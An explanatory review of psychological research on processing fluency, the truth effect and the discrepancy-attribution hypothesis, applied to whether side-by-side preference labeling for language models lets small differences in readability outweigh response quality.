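# Relative processing ease and side-by-side judgment: does comparing two texts magnify small differences in fluency?

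## What is processing ease, and what makes it relative?

Processing fluency, or processing ease, is how easily a person perceives, reads, understands or recalls something. Psychologists have studied it systematically since the 1980s, partly because it affects judgments that should have little to do with it. People tend to rate a statement as truer, a name as more familiar and a picture as prettier when it takes them less effort to process. Much of this influence seems to depend on whether ease varies among the items a person is judging or differs from what the person expected.

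Developers of language models create such differences in processing ease when they ask people, known as labelers, to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Comparing the responses may give a small gap in ease more weight, relative to their quality, than it would have if the labeler rated each response alone. Few studies have tested this directly with human labelers, so most of the evidence for or against the idea comes from experiments that psychologists ran for other reasons.

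In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) paraphrased "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys", and they pretested their paraphrases for equal content. Suppose a labeler finds the first sentence slightly easier to read. If she sees only one of the two and has to score it from 1 to 7, she has no particular reason to notice how easy it was to read, and she might give either version a 6. If she sees both and has to choose, they differ only in wording, so she may choose the first because it is easier to read.

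The scores are invented, and the example is also too easy because the two answers are equally good. A labeler who lets processing ease break a tie does little harm. The choice is harder when the clumsier answer is also the more accurate one.

### Kinds of ease, and the gap between speed and feeling

Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness*, sort fluency by the kind of mental work involved. Perceptual fluency is the ease of identifying a thing's physical form, and it rises with sharper contrast, longer display or previous exposure. Conceptual fluency is the ease of working out what something means and how it fits with what a person already knows. Retrieval fluency is the ease of bringing something to mind from memory. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) found that people judged words that start with "r" to be more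 common than words with "r" in third place. Words with "r" in third place are actually more common, but words that start with "r" come to mind more readily.

A labeler who reads a chatbot's answer could encounter all of these forms of fluency. Cramped formatting lowers perceptual fluency, a badly ordered explanation lowers conceptual fluency, and retrieval fluency matters when she tries to remember whether a claim is right. A text can also be high in one form and low in another. Reber and colleagues mention the "washing clothes" paragraph, a passage from memory research that describes doing laundry without naming it. Its words are all simple, but readers who aren't given the title struggle to follow it.

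Measured ease also differs from felt ease. Measured ease is speed or accuracy, such as reading time or the number of errors, and felt ease is what the person reports. The two usually go together, though the feeling seems to combine several processes. In an experiment by Reber and Wurtz (2001), contrast with the background affected how well people detected degraded shapes, but symmetry did not. Symmetry affected how well they told shapes apart, and contrast had only a marginal effect on this. Both properties affected how easy people rated the shapes to process. Reber, Wurtz and Zimmermann (2004), in *Exploring "fringe" consciousness*, found a similar split with words. Contrast affected how well people detected briefly flashed words, and font affected how well they identified words at longer exposures.

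Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, point out that people recognize a familiar face very fast without any sense that the task was easy, and argue that such unfelt fluency can still shift an evaluation. Researchers seldom ask participants how easy something felt. They vary something that should change ease and look for a change in ratings of truth or familiarity. So a difference in reading time between two responses does not establish that a labeler felt a difference in ease, and a labeler who reports no difference may still have responded to one.

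Psychologists disagree about whether fluency has the same influence on judgment however it arises. Vogel and colleagues argue that it doesn't, based on two experiments in which they varied content repetition and visual contrast independently. Repetition had the stronger effect on judgments of truth, and contrast had the stronger effect on judgments of beauty. The question "Which response is better?" is vaguer than a question about truth or beauty. If Vogel and colleagues are right, a labeler who takes it as a question about content should respond more to clear explanation than to clean typography, but their data don't show this.

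### From ease to judgment

The truth effect, one of two effects that dominate the research, is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for the inflated results of small studies.

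People also come to like words, faces, brand names and sounds more after encountering them repeatedly, a tendency called the mere-exposure effect. According to Winkielman and colleagues, the prevailing explanation is that repetition makes these things easier to process.

Repetition is a slightly awkward way to study ease because it also changes other things. Some researchers explain the truth effect by the links that repetition strengthens among concepts in memory, an explanation that Ye and colleagues consider compatible with fluency. Experiments that change ease without repetition are therefore useful. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read on a white background. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly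 visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) found a comparable effect on liking, with people rating simple shapes more favorably when they saw them for longer or in higher contrast.

*A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder, 2013) proposes that ease affects a rating in three steps. The person has to experience the ease, then attribute it to the thing being judged, then interpret what it means for the question at hand.

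Experimenters can interfere with the last two steps. Winkielman and Fazendeiro (2001) put a word before each picture and found that people liked a picture more when the word was related to it. The preference disappeared among participants who were told that background music might be influencing their reactions, because they attributed the pleasant feeling to the music instead of the picture. Experimenters can also change how people interpret ease. Unkelbach (2007) taught participants that statements shown in high contrast were usually false. When he later repeated some statements, participants judged the repeated ones less likely to be true, the reverse of the normal truth effect. On this model, people use ease as a cue, much as they might use a school grade to guess at intelligence. The cue is often informative, but people can give it too much weight.

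### Three standards of comparison

Relative fluency is ease compared with some standard, and it enters at the first step, experience. Unkelbach and Greifeneder suppose that the mind constantly monitors its own processing and that a person notices the result mainly when it deviates from a baseline, an expectation or other comparable processes. A letter stands out in a row of digits, for example, as does a digit in a row of letters. For a reader, these three sources of deviation correspond to three practical standards.

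- **An item beside it.** The labeler has two responses on the screen, and one reads more smoothly than the other.
- **The items before it.** After ten dense responses, a plain one feels easy. After ten plain ones it is ordinary.
- **An expectation.** A reader braces for a hard explanation of tax law and gets a clear one. Under the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, she looks for a cause of the surprise and may credit the wrong one.

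An expectation needs no second text at all, so a response that a labeler sees entirely alone can still be relatively easy or hard.

Winkielman and colleagues think this emphasis on comparison goes too far. They accept that expectations matter but hold that part of the pleasure of ease is intrinsic, because smooth processing saves effort. They compare it to exercise, where two push-ups feel easy and twenty feel hard, whatever the person expected. If they are right, an easy-to-read response would have some advantage even when its reader has nothing to compare it with, and the open question is how much comparison adds.

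### Within-participants and between-participants designs

Whether a person can compare statements depends heavily on the experiment's design. In a within-participants design, each participant goes through all the conditions. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes the usual version, in which participants read or hear a set of statements and later judge the truth of a second set, about half of it old and half new. In a between-participants design, one group judges only old statements and another judges only new ones, and the researcher compares the two groups' averages.

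Consider someone in the group that gets only old statements. She may read forty easy statements in a row without meeting a harder one. The difference in ease exists only between her answers and those of strangers in the other group, and only the researcher has both. Her counterpart in the within-participants version meets easy and hard statements in alternation and can notice the change each time. The first person has a uniform list, the second a mixed list, and in one set of experiments the truth effect appeared only with mixed lists. (A within-participants design does not guarantee a mixed list. A researcher can present all the old statements in one block and all the new ones in another, which leaves a single point of change.)

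Researchers have good statistical reasons to prefer within-participants designs, since each person serves as her own control, but this preference has left little evidence from other designs. Of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, 361 came from designs in which each participant judged both old and new statements. The well-known average for the truth effect therefore comes almost entirely from situations where ease varies among the statements a person judges. The other 5 effect sizes came from designs with separate groups. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of design, but the estimate from those five has a confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect larger than the overall average.

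### How labelers judge responses

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use records of people's preferences to adjust it toward responses that people prefer. In single-response rating, a labeler reads a prompt and one response and scores the response, say from 1 to 7. In pairwise labeling, the labeler reads a prompt and two responses and says which is better. Pairwise labeling is the usual choice. The common argument for it is that people agree more easily on which of two responses is better than on exactly what a 5 means. Researchers on decision-making similarly distinguish between joint and separate evaluation of options.

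Labelers cannot read every response that a model produces during training, so developers use their labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a score. With single-response ratings, the developer can train it to predict the labeler's number directly. Pairwise labels contain no numbers, and the standard solution is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

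P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a gap of 1 about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices as well as possible. The developer then uses the reward model in place of the labelers. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

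The formula uses only the labeler's choice, so picking A for its accuracy and picking A because it read smoothly leave identical records. If labelers choose the smoother of two equally good responses 55 times in 100, the best-fitting score for the smoother one is 0.2 higher, and the language model is then trained using scores that include this gap.

Single-response rating is closer to a mixed list than to a uniform one. Someone who rates single responses for an afternoon reads dozens of them, some clear and some clumsy, and the earlier ones can serve as a standard for those that follow. Pairwise labeling adds a standard on the same screen, written in answer to the same prompt, and an instruction to compare. Truth-effect experiments usually present statements one after another, so even their mixed lists do not reproduce this side-by-side comparison.

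### Words, pictures and one-line statements

The material in these experiments is also far from what labelers read. Studies of liking mostly use shapes, faces, single words and brand names. Studies of perceived truth mostly use trivia and general-knowledge statements, according to *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026). A typical item from the first such experiment (Hasher and colleagues, 1977) was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, 309 of the 366 effect sizes came from standard statements of this sort and 43 from news headlines. The average effect was 0.41 for the statements and 0.17 for the headlines, so even a modest change of material can make a considerable difference.

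A chatbot's response often runs to several paragraphs, with both easy and hard passages, and a labeler has to weigh accuracy, completeness and tone together. Truth-effect researchers tend to pick statements whose truth their participants are unlikely to know, which lets ease influence judgments more. Labelers often know the subject or can look a claim up. But checking a long answer is tiring, and a labeler who skims may rely on how easily it reads. Effect sizes from one-line trivia therefore can't be assumed to hold for preference labels, and it is hard to guess whether they would be too large or too small.

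## Does unexpected ease count for more than expected ease?

Even when a person sees only one item, she can compare how easy it is to process with how easy she expected it to be. Whittlesea and Williams developed this idea to explain why people sometimes mistake new items for ones they have seen before. Earlier researchers, such as Jacoby and Dallas (1981), had proposed that people take easy processing as a sign of a previous encounter, which implies that the easier an item is to process, the more familiar it should seem.

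Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in *Why do strangers feel familiar, but friends don't*, argued that ease makes things feel familiar when it is unexpected. They reported cases in which moderately easy processing produced more familiarity than very easy processing, when the moderate ease was surprising. A woman who finds her brother in her kitchen recognizes him at once, but she doesn't get the feeling that she has seen his face somewhere before. She may get that feeling when she notices her pharmacist on a train, although she knows him less well and takes longer to place him.

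### From expectation to judgment

Their explanation, the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, has five steps.

1. A person forms an expectation of how easily she will process an item. She usually does this without noticing, and she draws on the task, the setting and whatever she can see of the item at first glance.
2. She processes the item and keeps track, in the background, of how well this is going.
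3. She notices that it is going better or worse than she expected.
4. She looks for a cause, which could be something about the item, her surroundings, her mood or her past.
5. She judges the item in light of the cause she has settled on. If she credits her past, the item feels familiar.

Whittlesea, Masson and Hughes (2005) describe the surprise as conscious, but say that people attribute it to the past unconsciously. A person feels that she has seen something before without reasoning her way to that conclusion.

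People do not go through these steps automatically every time they read. Whittlesea and Williams (2001), in the first part of *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis*, found that whether people perceive a discrepancy depends on the attitude they take toward their own processing, which in turn depends on the task and the context. People who look for the cause of the ease can also find the right one. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* reports experiments that used priming, which means presenting something just before an item to influence how people process it. Priming made participants more likely to call a face familiar only if they were unaware of the primes. Those who noticed the primes could attribute the ease to them rather than to having seen the face before.

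### Why "phrawg" seemed familiar

To separate surprise from ease, Whittlesea and Williams needed items that were easier to read than they looked. They used nonwords such as "phrawg", which looks odd but sounds like "frog" when read aloud. Participants read aloud a list that also contained ordinary words, such as "bottle", and awkward nonwords, such as "tlamnic", then said which items they had already seen in the experiment.

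Participants processed the ordinary words faster than the nonwords that sounded like words, such as "phrawg", but they mistook new items for old ones more often when the items were these nonwords. This suggests that familiarity doesn't simply follow ease, since the ordinary words would then have produced the most mistakes.

Some invented numbers may help to explain why. Suppose ease runs from 0 to 10. "Bottle" looks like a 9 and turns out to be a 9, and "tlamnic" looks like a 2 and turns out to be a 2, so neither leaves the reader anything to explain. "Phrawg" also looks like a 2, but turns out to be a 6 once she pronounces it. It is still harder than "bottle", but it is 4 points easier than she expected. She doesn't know why, and in a memory experiment, having seen it before is an obvious explanation.

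Whittlesea and Williams found a similar pattern with nonwords that don't sound like any real word. According to *False memories are not surprising* (Karpicke, McCabe and Roediger, 2008), participants studied a list of real words, irregular nonwords such as "stofwus", and regular nonwords such as "hension". In the memory test, they made the most false alarms (calling new items old) with the regular nonwords. *Fluency-based production and memorability-based reduction of false alarms in recognition memory* (Tam, 2006) likewise describes a higher false-alarm rate for "hension" than for words like "curtain" or nonwords like "stofwus".

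Under this hypothesis, "hension" surprises readers for a different reason than "phrawg", which is easier to read than its spelling suggests. "Hension" follows English spelling patterns, so it reads smoothly. Strings that read this smoothly usually mean something, so readers expect a meaning and don't find one. Both items seemed familiar, so the hypothesis is about mismatch with expectations, and unexpected ease is only one form of it.

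### When an expectation comes true

The standard can also change while the item stays the same. Whittlesea and Williams (2000), in *The source of feelings of familiarity*, found that items that seemed strongly familiar in isolation seemed new in the context of a rhyme or a related meaning. They concluded that people had applied a different standard to their own processing. People's performance seemed coherent to them in one context and incongruous in the other, but they did not perceive in either context the kind of discrepancy that makes an item feel familiar. Presumably, when a nonword only has to rhyme, people have no reason to wonder why it was easy to say.

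So far, the surprise has come from a wrong expectation. Whittlesea and Williams (2001), in the second part of *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis*, argued that people can also be surprised when an expectation turns out to be right. They put each word of a memory test at the end of a sentence. Some sentences made the word easy to predict, as in "She cleaned the kitchen with a broom". Others left many possibilities open, as in "She couldn't find a place to put the broom". In some trials, a quarter-second pause came before the last word.

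Participants made more false alarms after predictive sentences, but only when there was a pause. Whittlesea and Williams call this a surprising validation, in contrast to the surprising violation in the "phrawg" case. During the pause, the reader expects the sentence to end sensibly but isn't sure how. When "broom" appears, it fits better than she could have expected. Without the pause, she has no time to be uncertain, so nothing about the sentence seems to need explaining.

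A surprise of this kind can also affect later memory. In *Remembering after a perception of discrepancy* (2006), participants first encountered some words in a context meant to produce a surprising validation. They were later better at telling these words from new ones. But when asked whether a word had appeared once or twice, they tended to think that words from that context had appeared twice.

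### Two arguments or eight

Hansen and Wänke (2008), in *It's the difference that counts*, studied attitudes, which are closer than familiarity to what a labeler judges. They started from an effect of retrieval fluency that Wänke, Bless and Biller (1996), among others, had found. People who have to think of a few arguments for a position end up more favorable to it than people who have to think of many. Someone who easily thinks of two arguments may infer that the case is strong, while someone who struggles to think of eight may infer that it is weak, despite having more arguments.

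Hansen and Wänke asked whether this depends on how hard people expect the task to be. In one experiment, participants did five tasks. The first four got steadily harder for some participants and steadily easier for others, which led them to expect a hard or an easy fifth task. For the fifth, they were asked to think of either two or eight arguments for or against voting over the internet.

| First four tasks | Arguments requested | Expected difficulty | Actual difficulty | Compared with expectation |
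|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly hard | Two | Hard | Easy | Easier |
| Increasingly hard | Eight | Hard | Hard | The same |
| Increasingly easy | Two | Easy | Easy | The same |
| Increasingly easy | Eight | Easy | Hard | Harder |

The usual effect appeared only when the task was easier or harder than people expected. Among people who argued for internet voting, those surprised by how easily they found two arguments were more favorable to internet voting than those surprised by how hard it was to find eight. When the task was as difficult as expected, the number of arguments made no such difference.

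Being in a better mood after an unexpectedly easy task can't alone explain the effect, because the effect reversed for people who argued against internet voting. They became less favorable toward it when the arguments came with surprising ease, whereas a good mood alone would have made them more favorable. The surprise also doesn't seem to have made the task feel easier, since participants reported about the same ease whether or not they had expected it.

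Actual ease still matters, though the table could give the opposite impression. If the effect depends on actual ease minus expected ease, then for any fixed expectation, an easier task gives a larger result. People in the first two rows all expected a hard task, and the difference between actual and expected ease was larger for those who had to find only two arguments. Ease that people had already allowed for would have no effect.

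Another of their experiments isolates the effect of expectation better. Everyone did the same retrieval task, but priming gave some people a standard of ease and others a standard of difficulty. Changing only the standard changed people's attitudes.

Raghubir and Menon (2005), in *When and why is ease of retrieval informative?*, found a similar division in two experiments on attitudes and on how often people do things. When retrieval was about as easy as people expected, they based their judgments on what they had recalled. When it was easier or harder than expected, they used the ease itself. This matters for how people weigh ease against quality, because it suggests that they pay more attention to content when the processing doesn't surprise them.

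Expected ease can also affect judgment, though. Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch (1997) compared advertising slogans for a car brand. People liked the brand more when the slogan led them to expect that reasons for buying it would be easy to find than when it suggested that reasons would be hard to find. So people can use an expectation of ease as evidence in itself, as well as a standard for judging what comes afterward.

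### Can anyone measure the expectation?

The expectation that explains the result is different almost every time. With "phrawg" it comes from the spelling, with "hension" it is an expectation of meaning, and with "broom" it is an expectation that comes true. *The experience of memory* adds that people taking a memory test expect it to be difficult, so they are surprised when they process a new word with some ease. Each explanation is plausible, but if both met and unmet expectations can be surprising, researchers could explain nearly any pattern of errors after seeing it. To test the hypothesis properly, they have to set the expectation in advance or measure it separately.

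Hansen and Wänke did set it in advance, as did Whittlesea and Williams when they added the pause. Karpicke and colleagues tried to measure surprise. They used a memory illusion in which people study a list of related words, such as words about sleep, and later "remember" the word "sleep", which was not on the list. Whittlesea had argued that "sleep" seems familiar because it surprises people in the test. Karpicke and colleagues pointed out that nobody had asked participants whether they were surprised.

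In the first experiment, 20 students studied 14 lists of 15 words. For each word in the test, they rated how surprised they were to see it, from 1 (very surprised) to 5 (not very surprised), and then said whether it was old or new. They called the missing theme words old 64% of the time, compared with 57% for words they had actually studied. Yet both kinds of word received an average surprise rating of 3.6. Words from lists they had not studied were more surprising, at 2.8. Students tended to call surprising words new, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

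In a second experiment, participants rated how much they had expected to see each word, on a scale where 5 meant "very expected". They rated the theme words slightly higher than the words they had studied, 3.6 against 3.3. Karpicke and colleagues concluded that the theme words seem familiar because the related words have activated them in memory, so that people process them easily, and that surprise is not necessary.

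This is good evidence against the hypothesis as an explanation of that illusion, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis in general, because being surprised that a word is in the test is different from being surprised at how easily one reads it. A defender could also say that the surprise goes away once a person finds a cause for it, so the word just seems familiar by the time she rates it. But if the surprise is too brief to report, ratings can't confirm it either, and it becomes harder to see what would count against the hypothesis.

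Festag, Tarantini and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy attribution depends on retrieval context*, used word frequency instead of ratings. People generally find rare words harder to process than common ones, so a rare word that someone has just studied should be easier than she expects, while a common word is easy anyway. Researchers can identify rare words from word counts, so they don't have to infer the expectation from the result. Festag and colleagues also registered their predictions before collecting data.

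Their participants saw one list of words on a screen three times and heard another list once. In the test, they had 800 milliseconds per word and had to accept only the words they had heard. This left little time to recall where a word came from, so wrongly accepting a word from the screen was a sign that it merely felt familiar. When rare and common words were mixed together, participants made this error more often with rare words, a standardized difference of 0.54. When the two kinds came in separate blocks, the difference was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Correct acceptances followed the same pattern.

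The result supports the hypothesis, though not overwhelmingly. The error data were only 1.7 times as likely if mixing mattered as if it didn't, and the data for correct acceptances were 7.5 times as likely. In a second experiment, participants studied the words mixed together but took the test in blocks. The error data were nearly seven times as likely if rare and common words didn't differ as if they did, which suggests that the surprise arises during the test. The result for correct acceptances was inconclusive.

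Festag and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Westerman varied how often test words were easy to process. She flashed either the same word or a different one just before each test word. People were more likely to call the test word old when the two were identical, but this effect shrank as the share of identical pairs grew. Apparently people stop treating ease as a sign of anything in particular when they encounter it all the time.

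Aßfalg and Bernstein (2012), in *Puzzles produce strangers*, had less success with a prediction they derived from the hypothesis. They studied the revelation effect, in which people become more likely to call an item old just after solving a small problem. According to the hypothesis, this happens because the item seems surprisingly easy after a hard problem. Faces should normally produce no such effect if they are so alike that people compare individual features and disregard ease. Aßfalg and Bernstein reasoned that rating attractiveness would keep people from comparing features, but reassembling a picture would not.

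When participants rated upside-down faces for attractiveness and then saw them upright, they called 46% of the faces old, compared with 42% without the task, which fit the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicted no effect when participants instead assembled each face from ten scrambled pieces, but they called fewer faces old, 46% compared with 53%. A third experiment with upside-down puzzles gave almost the same result. The rival theories of the revelation effect didn't predict this decrease either, so it doesn't favor any of them. The prediction of no effect also relied on an extra assumption about when people examine features, and that assumption, rather than the hypothesis, may be wrong. But if the hypothesis needs a new assumption about people's strategies for each kind of material, it will be of limited use for predicting how they react to new material.

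### Other explanations for the false memories

Some researchers accept the results with nonwords but don't attribute them to surprise. Cleary, Morris and Langley (2007), in *Recognition Memory for Novel Stimuli*, found that regular spelling generally helps people tell old items from new ones. They suggest that regular spelling may increase false alarms only when the new items also resemble studied ones. If so, "hension" seems familiar because it is similar to something on the list, and no expectation is involved.

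Memorability is another possible explanation, and Tam's thesis gives it a role in reducing false alarms. Someone who sees "curtain" in the test might reject it because she thinks she would have remembered it. She may be less confident that she would have remembered "hension" because it doesn't mean anything. On this account, real words get fewer false alarms because people have an additional reason to reject them, whether or not the nonwords are surprising.

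*Wawk on the wild side* (Stefanova and Scheepers, 2025) describes an established finding that people have more trouble rejecting a nonword if it sounds like a real word, as "wawk" does. Whittlesea and Williams asked people whether an item was old, not whether it was a word, but "phrawg" sounds like "frog", which may interfere with both decisions. It is hard to say how much of the original effect this could explain. This interference doesn't apply to "hension", and Cleary and colleagues' explanation doesn't obviously apply to "phrawg", so critics need more than one explanation for results that the hypothesis explains alone.

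Researchers also dispute what people misattribute. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* accepts that people mistakenly attribute something to the past, but questions whether it is surprising ease. The next item should seem easier by contrast after a long, laborious solution than after a sudden one, so the surprising-ease hypothesis should predict a larger effect after laborious solutions. The paper favors treating surprise as part of the "aha" moment itself.

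None of these alternatives explains Hansen and Wänke's results, which involved no nonwords and no memory test. The case for expectations in attitude judgments therefore doesn't depend on which explanation of the "phrawg" results is right. But it rests on fewer experiments, and those were about how easily people think of arguments, not how easily they read them.

### What a labeler might expect

None of this work involved labelers or chatbot responses, so applying it to them requires inference. A labeler probably forms an expectation from the prompt, such as that an answer about tax law will be harder than one about boiling eggs. She may adjust it when she sees the response, because a solid block of text looks difficult and short paragraphs with headings look easy. If the block of text turns out to be clear, it is a little like "phrawg", and she may credit the writer with more skill than if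 the same explanation had looked simple from the start. A neatly formatted answer that turns out to have little in it is more like "hension". A feeling of familiarity would not help that response, and she may just be disappointed.

A labeler's experience should also matter. Someone who has read hundreds of chatbot responses expects smooth prose, so another smooth response gives her nothing to explain, but a clumsy one would stand out. If the hypothesis is right, experienced labelers may penalize unexpected difficulty more than they reward ordinary ease.

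Much would then depend on what she thinks caused the ease. If a response is easier than she expected, she could decide that the question was simpler than it looked, that she knows more about the subject than she thought, or that the response is good. Because she has been told to judge the response, its quality is a convenient explanation. The kind of ease may also matter. Brouillet (2026), in the preprint *When Prediction Errors Become Beliefs*, notes that researchers have found effects of unexpected ease less consistently for perceptual fluency than for conceptual fluency. He also proposes that a surprise affects belief only if it occurs while the person is making the judgment, but he has not tested this. If he is right, a surprisingly clear first paragraph may matter less by the time a labeler reaches the end of a long answer.

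In pairwise labeling, both responses share a prompt, so any expectation that comes from the prompt is the same for both. Suppose a labeler expects an ease of 4, and the two responses are a 7 and a 5. The surprises are 3 and 1, so the first response is ahead by 2. If she had expected an 8, the surprises would be −1 and −3, and the first response would still be ahead by 2. Subtracting the same expectation from both responses therefore can't favor either one. The expectation could still affect how much she relies on ease, if Raghubir and Menon's finding carries over to reading. And once she has read one response, she may expect the other to read the same way.

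Researchers could partly test this by showing labelers a prompt and the first line of a response, asking how easy they expect the rest to be, and then timing how long they take to read it. If unexpected ease matters most, the gap between expected and actual ease should predict their ratings better than reading time alone. The question would draw their attention to ease, so a second group would need to rate the same responses without being asked it.

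## Does ease still matter when every item is equally easy?

The other items on a list can set a standard of ease, just as a prompt or an odd spelling can. If relative fluency is what counts, an easy statement should benefit from its ease when the statements around it are harder, but benefit little or not at all when they are equally easy. Psychologists test this by changing how easy the statements are partway through a list, or by comparing people who get a mixed list with people who get a uniform one.

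### When the contrast changes

Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, varied the contrast between the text and its background. Participants read a series of statements in one contrast, then read a statement in the same contrast or a different one and rated how likely it was to be true. They rated high-contrast statements as more likely to be true than low-contrast ones when the contrast changed, but not when it stayed the same.

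Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put the effect of contrast in this experiment at 0.51 standard deviations. They give only 0.13 for Reber and Schwarz's earlier experiment with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". In that experiment, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 students judged 32 statements, so the low figure is unlikely to be due to a small sample. The order of the statements could explain part of the difference. If Reber and Schwarz showed the colors in random order, many statements would have followed one that was just as visible, whereas Hansen and colleagues designed their experiment around changes in visibility.

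*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009) applied the same idea to moral judgment. Participants read six short stories about moral violations, three in an easy format and three in a harder one. *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009), a blog post that quotes the paper, lists the stories, including a man punching another in a bar, a teacher burning the Australian flag in class and a family eating its dead dog. Some stories were as easy to read as the ones before them, and others were suddenly easier or harder. Participants considered a violation less wrong when the story was suddenly easier to read than when it was suddenly harder. When the ease didn't change, the format made no such difference.

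Laham and colleagues think that the easy stories account for most of this gap. Sudden ease made violations seem less wrong, but sudden difficulty barely made them seem worse. They see this as consistent with the truth judgments in Hansen and colleagues' experiment. But with only six stories, each participant could have encountered very few changes in ease, which is weak evidence for a claim about moral judgment in general.

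*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies, one of them preregistered, that failed to reproduce the effect on truth. Aktepe and Heck varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast, and in one condition had participants calibrate the colors first. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did affect processing, but it didn't affect their truth judgments. An unexpected switch from low to high contrast made no difference either. After combining their data with published studies, they concluded that the effect of color contrast on truth may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

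The published estimates were already hard to reconcile. Silva and colleagues mention one of 0.12, from Parks and Toth (2006), and a range of 1.09 to 1.65, from Unkelbach (2007). Perhaps contrast is a poor way to influence judgments of truth, as Vogel and colleagues' findings on repetition and contrast suggest. But researchers would have to show that contrast and repetition make statements easier by the same amount before attributing the difference to the type of ease, since repetition could increase ease more.

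Neither absolute nor relative ease affected judgments of truth in Aktepe and Heck's studies, so their result doesn't favor either account. But the case for relative ease can't rely much on print contrast. The result also casts some doubt on the findings about moral judgments, since Laham and colleagues changed the legibility of text in a similar way.

### Old statements without new ones

The truth effect from repetition is better established, and Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) tested in *Mix me a list* whether it depends on mixing old and new items. In two experiments, participants encountered a set of items and later rated either a mixed list or a list of only old items. They rated repeated items as considerably truer and more likable than new ones in the mixed lists, but both effects disappeared when every item was old. For example, participants who saw only old items found them no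 more attractive than a control group did. Silva and colleagues put the truth effect in this study at 1.13, more than twice the average in the literature at the time.

Repetition probably made the items easier for the people with uniform lists too, since they had also seen the items before. But they had no harder items to compare them with, which is why Dechêne and colleagues argue that mixed lists contribute strongly to both effects.

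The uniform lists may have removed the truth effect by making the repetition obvious, as well as by removing the comparison. Someone who recognizes every statement on a list is very likely to realize why they are all easy to read. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, point out that if the source of ease is conspicuous, people may correctly attribute it to repetition, and the truth effect could then disappear. In a mixed list, participants have to work out for each statement whether they have seen it before, so they are more likely to make a mistake. A uniform list of statements that were easy for some other reason would separate the two explanations.

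List composition also matters in experiments that don't manipulate ease. In *Mixed in a world of truth and lies*, participants answered general-knowledge questions either truthfully or with a lie they made up. People who did both remembered their lies better than their true answers, though they had predicted the opposite. Memory and predictions differed little between people who only lied and people who only told the truth. Mixing items can apparently change how people process them as well as how they judge them, possibly because one kind attracts more attention. This could also explain some of the effect of mixed lists on judgments of truth and liking.

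The Truth Effect Database, a large collection of trial-by-trial data, might contain more uniform lists. It currently covers 56 studies with 12,002 participants and 778,741 trials. In its illustrative meta-analysis, the difference between old and new statements is 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84). The database includes only studies with open data, which may partly explain why this figure is higher than other averages.

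This analysis includes only tests that mixed old and new statements, so it can't show what happens in a uniform list. The lists also varied little in how mixed they were, since exactly half of the statements were repeated in almost 89% of the procedures in TED. Researchers could still look for effects of order within the lists. If comparison with the preceding item matters, an old statement should seem truer just after a new one than after another old one. With this many trials, even a small difference should be detectable, provided the data include the order in which people saw the statements.

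### Rating the same statement twice

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, distinguishes two measures of the truth effect. The within-items criterion is the increase in a statement's truth rating between the first time participants read it and a later time. The between-items criterion is the difference between their ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test. Both measures normally come from a single group of people, so the names don't refer to within-participants and between-participants designs.

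*Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) used the between-items criterion in its first experiment. Participants sorted 20 statements, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon", into topics. After ten minutes on another task, they rated those statements and 20 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

The two criteria can give different results if old and new statements influence each other's ratings. Suppose people rate a statement 3.5 on average when everything on the list is new, and 3.8 when they see it again among new statements. They rate those new statements 3.3, although pretests showed them to be just as believable. The within-items effect is 0.3 (3.8 − 3.5) and the between-items effect is 0.5 (3.8 − 3.3). The additional 0.2 arises because people rate new statements lower when the list also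 contains old ones.

The 2010 meta-analysis did find a larger between-items effect. Henderson and colleagues reprint its estimates by the time between the first and second encounter:

| Time between encounters | Same statement, rated twice | Old against new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.24 (9 studies) | 0.49 (25 studies) |
| Within a week | 0.45 (11 studies) | 0.44 (14 studies) |
| Longer | 0.45 (10 studies) | 0.49 (12 studies) |

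The within-items estimates average 0.39 when weighted by the number of studies, while the overall between-items estimate is 0.49. Supporters of the relative account interpret this difference as a sign that old statements gain credibility and new ones lose it.

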